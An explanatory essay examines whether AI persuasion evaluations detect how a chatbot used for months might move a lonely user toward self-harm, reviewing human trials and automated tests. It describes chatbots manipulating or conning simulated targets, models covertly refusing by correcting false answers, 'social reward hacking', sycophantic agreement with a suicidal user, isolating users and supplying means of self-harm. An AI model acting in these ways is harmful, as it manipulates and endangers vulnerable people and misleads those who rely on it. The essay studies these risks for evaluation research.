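# Persuasion toward self-harm and persuasion toward belief change in AI evaluations

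## The two kinds of influence and the argument about them

Persuasion evaluations test how well an AI system can change what people think or do. Developers run some before releasing a model, and researchers run others to compare models. In a typical test, the system has a short conversation with a persuadee (the person, or model playing a person, it tries to persuade), and the persuadee answers a question about their opinion. A separate worry is that some people talk to a chatbot for months, grow attached to it and come to harm. It is unclear whether the test results apply to such cases at all.

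Two invented users show the difference. In an online study, Ines rates her support for a tax on second homes at 40 out of 100, argues about it with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rates her support at 52. She may forget the conversation within days. Owen, who is not in a study, starts talking to a chatbot at night after moving to a new city and continues for months. He tells it things he tells nobody else and stops answering his friends' messages. By spring he sees self-harm as a reasonable response to his life. No single conversation caused this change. Nobody asked him for a rating along the way, and it isn't obvious what question would have detected the change.

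### What the words mean

"Influence" covers both cases. Persuasion is narrower and means an intentional attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses it as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, which works openly through arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits a person's reasoning or feelings, for example through deception. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes much the same distinction. It adds that the process of manipulation harms people by bypassing their judgement, even when the outcome isn't harmful.

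Neither word quite fits Owen's case. Ines's chatbot had instructions to argue for the tax, but Owen's may have had no aim beyond keeping a pleasant conversation going. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They suspect it is most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. If Owen's chatbot was not trying to persuade, a test that looks only for attempts to persuade would miss the case.

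A conversation can change a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and psychologists distinguish between these. A belief is something the person takes to be true, such as "this tax would raise rents". An attitude is a judgement of something as good or bad. For actions, *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* defines it as a belief about whether the behaviour is favourable or unfavourable. An intention is roughly an instruction to oneself to act, and behaviour is what the person then does. In the theory of planned behaviour, a widely used model, attitudes, social pressure and the person's sense of how hard the act would be all feed into intentions, which feed into behaviour. These links are loose, and intentions rarely if ever account for all the variation in what people do, which is the gap named in the title of *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*. Ines's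 rating records an attitude, and the change in it, measured against her earlier answer or a control group, is an opinion shift.

Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to another, relies on them for comfort and feels distress at separation. A parasocial relationship is a felt relationship with a media figure, character or machine that does not return it as a person would. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how audiences relate to performers, and later researchers stressed that the relationship outlasts the programme, according to *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*. Chatbots fit the old definition less well because they reply personally and in real time, which *Loneliness to consumption intention* suggests may make the bond feel mutual. A companion app is a chatbot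 built for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or Character.AI. Owen might not be using one, since people also turn to general-purpose chatbots for company.

Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, applies the term whatever the apparent purpose of the act (*Terms used in this guideline*). The term also covers suicide and attempted suicide, except where a study separates them. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. Most young people who have thoughts of self-harm or suicide do not act on them, so *Exploring risk and protective factors which distinguish suicidal and self-harm behaviours* (Etherson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the thoughts from the acts.

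### How researchers measure influence

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance. Suppose a thousand people sign up, and a coin toss decides whether each one talks to a chatbot about the tax. The two groups should then be alike, on average, in age, politics, mood and everything else. If they differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the conversation caused the difference. The effect a trial measures depends on what the control group does. In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues, everyone rates a belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and the control group reads information cards instead of chatting. The cards favour one side, as the chatbot does, so the comparison measures the effect of the chat beyond that of one-sided information.

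Results usually come in one of two units. One is the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. If 40% of the control group supports a tax and 45% of the chatbot group does, the effect is five percentage points, although support is an eighth higher in relative terms. Some researchers also use percentage points for gaps on a 0-to-100 rating scale. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) does this in a four-week trial of chatbots that varied in how much they behaved like a friend.

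The other unit, the standard deviation (SD), measures how widely answers are spread. If ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and an SD of 20, about two thirds of them lie between 30 and 70. A four-point shift is then 0.2 SD. Readers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales.

Effects in either unit are normally group averages. A mean shift of four points could come from everyone moving four points, or from one person in ten moving forty while the rest don't move. The difference matters to anyone worried about Owen.

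The last term is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It comes from psychology, where researchers use noisy tools like survey questions to study abstract things like personality, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks the idea into questions that an evaluator can check. One is whether the test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure (content validity). Another is whether scores correlate with an outside outcome that they should track (criterion validity). Ines's two ratings may measure her short-run opinion well. The problem arises if someone averages the ratings of a thousand people like Ines and treats the result as a measure of a chatbot's power over people in general, including Owen.

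### The argument

Kirk and colleagues voice the core suspicion in their paper on alignment: research on AI political persuasion typically looks at single exchanges, and so it "may underestimate persuasive influence in sustained AI-human relationships". Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, make a broader case. They argue that many harms from chatbots build up over time, and that persuasion spread thinly across many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one. Applied to self-harm and written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

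1. Persuasion evaluations mostly measure short-run shifts in stated opinion.
2. Self-harm is an outcome about which an average opinion shift says little.
3. Attachment makes people easier to influence.
4. Attachment to chatbots grows with sustained use.
5. In some users such influence has run toward self-harm.
6. Existing self-harm safety tests do not measure it either.

Therefore a model can pass today's tests and still carry this risk.

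The conclusion is limited to what can be inferred from a good test result. It leaves open how many models carry the risk and how many users are affected. It could hold even without premises 3 and 4, because if chatbots have moved some users toward self-harm by any route, and no test measures this, a model can pass and still be dangerous. But premises 3 and 4 supply a mechanism that gives a reason to expect more danger after six months of use than after ten minutes. Companion services have hundreds of millions of users between them, and in a population that size some people will harm themselves whatever their chatbot does. Without a mechanism, it is hard to tell the cases behind premise 5 from self-harm that would have happened anyway.

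### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 would fail if the evaluations in common use followed real people for months and recorded what they did. Some evaluations already do part of this. Akbulut and colleagues follow the final rating with behavioural tasks, which in the policy trials are a petition and a donation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) follows behaviour for a week. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found outcomes in the literature ranging from attitude change to behavioural intention and compliance. Automated tests vary even more. Among the nine that Dementaviciute and colleagues compare, one counts the dollars a simulated persuadee donates and another checks whether the persuadee utters a codeword. "Stated opinion" is therefore too narrow a description of what the field measures, but "short-run" is more accurate and matters more to the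 argument.

A correlation would be enough to support premise 2. If the models that shift opinions on tax most also left vulnerable users closest to self-harm, the opinion score would have criterion validity and could serve as a warning sign, even though it measures something else. Testing this directly would mean trying to push people toward self-harm, which nobody can ethically do. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in manipulative conversations, left out such scenarios to protect its participants and acknowledges that its data may understate manipulation where more is at stake. Evidence for or against this premise will probably remain indirect.

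To test premise 3, researchers would need to vary attachment by random assignment and then give everyone the same advice. If attached users followed it no more often than the others, that would be evidence against the premise. Kirk and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite: attached users may feel indebted to the system or want to please it, and people accept advice more readily from those they feel close to. But the research on advice concerns bonds between humans and may not apply to bonds with AI. A survey that found attached users more suggestible would not settle the question, because suggestible people may be more likely to get attached.

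Premise 4 implies that attachment grows over weeks of use, so it would count against the premise if attachment stayed flat or fell, as it might once the novelty wears off. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues track sadness when the conversations end, feeling understood, reliance on the AI and comfort with disclosing personal things. One of these could rise while another falls, in which case whether attachment grows would depend on which measure is meant.

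Premise 5 is the hardest to refute because it applies only "in some users". One well-documented case would establish it, so a critic would have to rebut every case. The lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users contain allegations, not findings. The main difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the chatbot, since people may seek one out because they are already in distress. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the available evidence as identifying plausible risks. It calls for studies that follow people over time and separate the chatbot's effect from their existing circumstances before anyone draws stronger conclusions.

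Premise 6 as written would be false if even one safety test in use today ran over many sessions, let something like a bond develop, and scored whether the user ended up nearer to self-harm. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why many sessions are needed by contrasting a user who refers to depressive thoughts in one session with a user whose references form a trend over time. An evaluator who reads only one session cannot tell these users apart.

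### The rival view

Some researchers would object to the story of Owen because they think attachment to a chatbot mostly comforts people and may protect them. Kirk and colleagues list hoped-for benefits from the literature, including better mood, less loneliness, advice without judgement and relief from suicidal ideation. They also list fears that people will become dependent on chatbots and spend less time with other people.

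Theories of suicide offer a mechanism for the hopeful side. In the interpersonal theory, as Etherson and colleagues summarise it, the desire for suicide arises when a person both feels like a burden and lacks a sense of belonging. In the three-step theory, suicidal thoughts escalate when pain exceeds connectedness. If the nightly conversations gave Owen any real sense of connection, both theories would predict a lower risk. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* similarly raises the possibility that parasocial relationships in general make up for ties that people lack in real life. The prediction of lower risk depends on whether a bond with a machine counts as connectedness in the sense these theories need, which is an open question.

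The rival view also changes what premise 3 implies. If attachment makes people easier to influence, it presumably does so toward good ends as well as bad. An attached Owen might listen when the chatbot urges him to ring a friend or see a doctor, even if other users would not. Attachment would then strengthen the effect of whatever the chatbot says, and the danger would lie in its replies, which ordinary safety tests do examine. Defenders of the argument can answer that the replies could together cause harm over several months without any one of them looking wrong.

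Attachment can comfort most users and still harm a few, so the mild form of the rival view does not refute the conclusion. The stronger form, that attachment prevents more self-harm than it contributes to, does not refute it either, but it changes what anyone should do about it. A test that marked models down for warmth would push developers toward colder chatbots, and some lonely people would lose support that had been keeping them safe.

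## How persuasion evaluations measure belief change

Some persuasion evaluations test the system on people. Others are automated, with a second language model either playing the person being persuaded or acting as an LLM judge, which scores the system's text against written criteria. Automated tests cost less and can include topics that nobody would try out on a person, but they only measure a machine's reaction.

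### A human experiment, step by step

Most experiments with human participants measure people's opinions before and after an attempt to change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a simple version of this design in April 2024. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words written by a person or a Claude model, and rated the claim again. The score was the second rating minus the first. The 56 claims came from topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. One claim was that emotional AI companions should be regulated. Most participants either kept their original rating or raised it by one point. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, was about as persuasive as the human writers.

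As a check, Anthropic also showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Ratings hardly moved, so participants were probably not just agreeing with whatever they read. But this check can't measure how far a loosely held opinion would have drifted without any argument, which later experiments measure with a randomised control group. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not measured longer-term effects or what people went on to do.

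Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a fuller version of the design, with a live conversation in place of the written argument. It runs like this:

1. The participant rates their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. (They answer three questions, and the researchers average the answers.)
2. Software picks a conversation partner at random, who may be an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control partner. Nobody tells the participant whether the partner is human.
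3. The persuader argues for the stance, whatever the participant's first rating was.
4. The two exchange typed messages for between two and ten turns. The median conversation took six turns and 14 minutes.
5. The participant answers the same three questions again.

People in the control group also have a conversation, but theirs is with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. They spend time chatting with a machine as the others do, but without any attempt to persuade them.

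Suppose Ines is one of a thousand people in such a study, and the stance is that the government should tax second homes. Half talk to the persuasive chatbot and half are in the control group. Both groups start with an average rating of 45. Afterwards, the chatbot group averages 59 and the control group 47. The chatbot group rose by 14 points, but the control group's rise suggests that two of those points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time they see a question. The effect is the remaining 12 points.

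Ines's rise from 40 to 52 is not an effect in this sense. Her answer might also have risen after a chat about recycling, and researchers cannot observe what she would have said in that case.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, AI models and several groups of people with increasing skill and preparation argued for one of ten UK policy stances. The groups included laypeople, some of whom had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid to do research. The best performers in every group could win a cash bonus, of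 up to £1,000 for all but the untrained laypeople.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points above control) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching gave debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap a little, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups that talked to humans.

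The AI lost its lead when the researchers cut its messages from nearly 300 words to roughly 50, about the length the debaters had managed, and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Under these limits, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, so the AI's lead appears to have come largely from saying more.

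The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus, so donating cost them something, but not much. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large.

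### What was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the persuadees again. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people re-rated the stances they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

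Other studies found that the effect faded more slowly, but they followed up sooner. In an earlier set of experiments on political issues, described below, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. In a 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, the reduction in belief had not changed substantially after two months. These studies covered different topics and used different models, so their results can't be combined to show how fast effects fade. But they suggest that a shift can look durable after a few weeks and be mostly gone within a year.

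The follow-up matters for premise 1 because "short-run" can refer to how long an effect is measured or how long the exposure lasts. Here the effect was measured over ten months, but the exposure was still 14 minutes. Researchers can follow people for years without learning what happens to someone like Owen, who has the next conversation the following night. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. They also note that their persuaders and persuadees were strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, so AI might not beat a persuader whom the audience already trusts. This also raises the question of what an AI could do once the audience trusts it.

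### Why facts do most of the work

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to show the link between factual claims and persuasion at scale. The "levers" are things a developer or campaigner can adjust, such as the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it has about the user. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

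The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values, to ask about the user's own experience and listen, and to provide facts and evidence. A basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The facts prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

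Claims did not have to be true to persuade, but there was no sign that falsehood itself helped. The facts prompt made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive while lowering its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the later contest with human experts, persuadees could barely tell which partners had made things up. In the levers study, a model told to use invented information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

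Personalisation increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points when models knew a user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also the user's age, gender and politics. This result does not establish a limit on what Owen's chatbot could do with what it knows about him. The chatbot has months of his confidences, whereas the models in this study had a paragraph about a tax and a few demographic facts, which they used to argue about politics.

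In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of facts more directly by removing them. American adults who believed in a conspiracy theory described it in their own words, and a model turned each description into a statement that the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then argued against the theory over three messages. In the standard version, average belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, average belief fell 3.8 points.

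The researchers also varied other features of the conversation one at a time. They instructed the chatbot to inform people rather than persuade them, told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, or presented the exchange as a debate. None of these changes clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, which produced an estimated 79% of the effect. Belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, so rating the belief twice accounted for very little of the effect.

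Costello and colleagues also had a model rate how much each opening message relied on different strategies. Messages with more facts and evidence were associated with larger drops in belief. Messages that did more to build rapport, by validating the participant or finding common ground, were no more effective. The version that only informed people scored much lower on rapport than the standard version but worked just as well.

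Persuasion may depend on more than the number of facts presented. Costello and colleagues' first experiment could only have detected large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a modest contribution from warmth. Their "no facts" instruction also removed reasoning and citations. A version with half as many words and a third fewer claims worked at least as well as the standard one, which suggests that relevance can matter more than volume. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the effect of the facts prompt depends on the model. In two experiments with 19,145 people, the prompt made Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models less so. GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

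Still, the studies broadly agree that in short exchanges about politics or conspiracy theories, chatbots persuade mainly through factual argument, and friendliness adds little. This is weak evidence that a warm relationship with a chatbot would not endanger Owen. Costello and colleagues measured the effect of a friendly tone in the opening message from a chatbot that participants had never spoken to before, so participants had no time to become attached to it.

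The finding also shows that a developer who uses these tests to find the most persuasive model will tend to pick the one that produces relevant-sounding facts the fastest. If Owen's chatbot influences him, it is unlikely to do so by making 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes. The worry is about the chatbot keeping him company, and a model could be very good at that even if it scored poorly on a test of policy arguments.

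### Experiments that score actions

The donation experiment measured more than opinions, and so did a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 14,779 people in the UK and had AI models try to persuade them to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the welfare of pigs. The conversations averaged seven minutes. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

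The share of people who signed the petitions rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that talked about a neutral topic. The AI also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions. So AI conversations can change what people do, at least when the action is easy and immediately available.

The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlations between effects on opinion and effects on signing were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2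 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix all the techniques.

A correlation based on eight or fifteen points is imprecise, so these results could have missed a moderate relationship. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But the two outcomes also responded to different things, which is harder to attribute to noise. In conditions where people felt they had learned more from the conversation, opinions changed more, but people were no more likely to sign. Opinions also changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. An opinion test would largely miss the effect on these supporters, because their opinions changed little.

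This is a problem for using opinion scores as a proxy for behaviour, even in a harmless setting where both concern the same petition. Opinions on a housing tax are much less closely related to self-harm than an opinion on a petition is to signing it.

Akbulut and colleagues also score actions, in an evaluation that Google DeepMind used for the safety documentation of its Gemini 3 Pro model. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model could change people's beliefs and their behavior in the commitment and money tasks that followed. Results differed by domain and country, and the researchers conclude that developers should test a system in the high-stakes settings where people will use it. That advice would count against applying any of these results to emotional support, which the studies did not cover.

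For ethical reasons, the researchers kept the stakes well below the "significant harm" at which the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices. They measured small, mostly symbolic losses and treated them as an indicator of more serious harm. The studies were not designed to test whether these losses are a good indicator, and that remains an open question.

### Automated tests and their disagreements

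Because automated tests need no human participants, researchers can run many of them on the same models and see whether the results agree. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this in October 2026 with nine published tests and fifteen models, from small open models to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For every test that needed a persuadee, they used the same model in that role, so that the choice of persuadee would not cause differences in the results.

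Some of the tests involve rational persuasion. In one, the model argues for a debatable claim over four rounds, and a simulated persuadee rates its support for the claim before and after. In another, the model rewrites a text to make it more convincing, and a scoring program trained on human judgements compares the two versions. Other tests, including two from OpenAI, involve manipulation. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from a simulated target who has $100. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without noticing the manipulation.

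Each test ranks the fifteen models from most to least persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average across pairs of tests was 0.25, excluding one test that gave unstable results, and including that test barely changed it. Most of the tests gave consistent results when repeated, so random noise can't explain much of the disagreement. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

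The limited agreement between tests came mostly from the weak models, which ranked near the bottom on nearly every test. Among the five strongest models, which regulators and developers worry about most, the average correlation between tests was zero, so their ranking depends largely on which test is used.

How well a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on another seems to depend a good deal on the type of task. The five rational persuasion tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other. The three reliable manipulation tests averaged 0.03, so a model's rank on one barely predicted its rank on another. With so few tests, this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, models may not have a general manipulativeness that a test could measure. A good result on a test of tricking someone out of money would then be little guide to other kinds of manipulation, let alone to an influence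 that may not be manipulation at all.

Results can also depend on who the persuadee is. In one of the nine tests, the model tries to persuade two simulated people to eat less meat, one easy to persuade and the other hard. Models that did better with one tended to do worse with the other (a correlation of −0.30). The test was small, and both persuadees were the same language model with different instructions, but the result is a reason not to assume that the model with the most influence over an average user also has the most influence over a vulnerable one.

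### Ability and willingness

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay and refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. The model ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. Its low manipulation scores mostly reflect its refusal to take part. When the researchers excluded refusals and empty replies, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

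Models can also refuse without saying so. In one test, the model must write a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of defending it. This gave it a low score on the usual measure, which understated its ability to deceive. When it did argue for the false answer, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

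Whether to count refusals as failures depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to release a model may care mainly about how it will behave with users, including its refusals. But a score that combines refusals with persuasive ability hides how well the model can persuade, which matters if a user gets around the refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals and ability separately.

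All nine tests prompt the model to persuade, so they measure how well it persuades on request and how often it agrees to. Owen's chatbot received no such request, so a high refusal rate on a manipulation test is weak evidence of safety for him.

### A test that counts attempts

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured only models' willingness to persuade. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval records whether a model tries, regardless of whether it succeeds. They reason that a failed attempt can still be dangerous because the same message might work on someone else.

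The researchers give the tested model a statement and tell it to persuade a user to believe the statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each message, another copy of GPT-4o judges whether the tested model tried to persuade. This judge agreed with the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time. It could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was, so the score is yes or no.

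The 600 statements fall into six groups of a hundred. Two groups are harmless, and the others cover controversial issues, conspiracy theories, the weakening of human control over AI, and acts that nearly everyone would call harmful. All ten models tried to persuade on the harmless topics, but they differed widely on the harmful acts. Claude 4 Opus tried in about 30% of cases, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in more than half. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The results still show that a model can have strong safeguards on one subject and weak ones on another. GPT-4.1, for example, refused outright on human trafficking but tried to persuade on more than 15% of the topics about physical violence.

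Self-harm is not one of the harmful subjects. The five in the test are physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture, all of which are things people do to others. The omission leaves open how a model would respond to an instruction to encourage self-harm, and the uneven results across subjects are a good reason not to guess. (Tests of how models reply to users in crisis do exist, but they are a separate kind of test and don't ask the model to persuade anyone.)

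Adding self-harm to the list would fill an obvious gap, but the test would still differ from Owen's situation. The simulated user begins by rejecting the idea, whereas a person at risk may already be thinking about it and may bring it up first. In that case the danger is that the model agrees, which doesn't look much like an attempt to change someone's mind. Kowal and colleagues count reinforcing an existing belief as an attempt, and their software can run other cases, but the reported experiments only cover users who start out opposed.

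The length of the conversation is another limit. The researchers settled on three turns as the standard because, when conversations ran for ten, the models drifted off topic or began to flatter the user, and so tried to persuade less often. Three turns make sense if the aim is to measure whether a model follows an instruction to persuade. For a lonely user, however, the flattery that begins after a few turns may be exactly what an evaluator should examine.

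Counting attempts also can't replace measuring effects. In the human studies by Akbulut and colleagues, one group talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, and another talked to a model with the same hidden goal but no such instructions. The researchers compared how often each model used manipulative techniques with how much it influenced people. More manipulation did not consistently mean more influence, so an evaluator can't infer either one from the other.

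### What the tests vary and what they leave out

Premise 1 is right that exposure in these tests is short, but wrong that they measure only opinions. The persuadee also has no history with the system in any of the tests. Other research has studied longer exposure, including a trial that spread covert persuasion over eight weeks, but persuasion scores are still usually based on a single brief exchange.

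The table compares the tests on the features that would matter most for Owen. "Memory" means the system carries what it learned about the person it is persuading from one session to the next. "Not selected" means researchers did not choose participants for being vulnerable, although some may have been vulnerable.

| Test | Length | Sessions | Memory | Prior relationship | What it scores | Vulnerability of the persuadee |
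|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | One 250-word argument | One | None | None | Opinion | Not selected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, levers | 9 minutes on average | One, with a follow-up after a month in one experiment | None | None | Opinion | Not selected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert contest | Median 14 minutes | One per issue, with a follow-up after 5 to 10 months | None | None | Opinion | Not selected |
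| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Median 10 minutes | One, with a follow-up after 4.5 months | None | None | Money given | Not selected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 7 minutes on average | One | None | None | Signatures, money given, opinion | Not selected |
| Chen and colleagues | Median 7 turns | One | None | None | Opinion | Not selected |
| Costello and colleagues | One to three AI messages | One | None | None | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Believers in the theory, otherwise not selected |
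| Akbulut and colleagues | At least 5 turns | One | None | None | Belief, commitment, money | Not selected |
| Nine automated tests in Dementaviciute and colleagues | One text to 15 rounds | One | None | None | Simulated opinions and actions, or a judge's score | Simulated; one test includes anxious and emotionally sensitive personalities |
| Kowal and colleagues | 3 rounds | One | None | None | Whether the model tries to persuade | Simulated, and strongly opposed at the start |

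## Why self-harm differs from a changed opinion

Premise 2 is that we can learn little about self-harm from an average shift in opinion. The petition experiments give this some support, because the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not reliably collect the most signatures. Self-harm is much further removed from an opinion about a tax than signing a petition is from an opinion about that petition. A chatbot can also contribute to self-harm without persuading anyone of anything.

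### Five ways a chatbot could contribute

Suppose Owen tells his chatbot that his friends would be better off without him. How the chatbot responds, then or over the following weeks, could contribute to self-harm in at least five ways.

A chatbot could bring up self-harm and argue for it when a user, Owen, has said only that he feels low. If the chatbot is following instructions or pursuing some goal of its own, it is persuading him. A test like the one by Kowal and colleagues would record the attempt if self-harm were one of its topics.

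The chatbot could agree with reasons that Owen already has. He writes that he is a burden, and the chatbot replies that he is probably right. This is harder to judge, partly because a good therapist also takes such reasons seriously. Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, advise clinicians to acknowledge a person's reasons for dying with empathy while highlighting their reasons for living. A chatbot can acknowledge that Owen feels like a burden without confirming that he is one. Both replies would be warm and might begin by repeating what he said, so a quick reader could confuse them. The confirming reply is persuasion if the chatbot is trying to strengthen his belief, but it is less clear whether it counts as persuasion if the chatbot confirms whatever users tell it.

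The chatbot could give practical help. Owen has made up his mind and asks for information that would make the act easier, and the chatbot supplies it, perhaps adding that it hopes he won't use it. His beliefs and wishes don't change, so this isn't persuasion, and no opinion scale would register it. It may still be the most dangerous of the five. Teismann and colleagues describe restricting access to means as one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide, and practical help makes access easier.

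The chatbot could draw Owen away from other people. For example, friends invite him to dinner, he says he's tired, and the chatbot tells him not to worry because it will be there all evening. If it also keeps telling him that his friends don't understand him, it is persuading him about his friends, not about self-harm. A chatbot that is just pleasant and always available isn't persuading him of anything, but he may still drift away from them.

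Finally, the chatbot could fail to respond to signs of danger. Owen mentions that he has given away his guitar because he won't be needing it, and the chatbot asks what he'll do with the space. An omission like this can't be persuasion. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that indirect signs are harder to detect than explicit statements, and that a chatbot that cuts off a user in crisis may do harm by abandoning them. A persuasion test would score a refusal to continue as safe, even though it could be the wrong response here.

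*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws some of these distinctions in its labels for the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It has separate labels for replies that acknowledge the feelings behind thoughts of self-harm, discourage self-harm or facilitate it. The chatbots encouraged self-harm or gave practical help with it in 9.9% of cases in which a user expressed such thoughts, but that figure combines the two. A developer would want separate figures, because a filter that blocks dangerous information would stop the practical help but not the encouragement.

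### Agreement without an aim

A chatbot might agree with everything users say without pursuing any goal, because its developer trained it on user ratings and users rated agreement highly. It would agree with a user named Owen when he writes on a Sunday afternoon that his friends are good to him, and also when he writes at two in the morning that they are sick of him.

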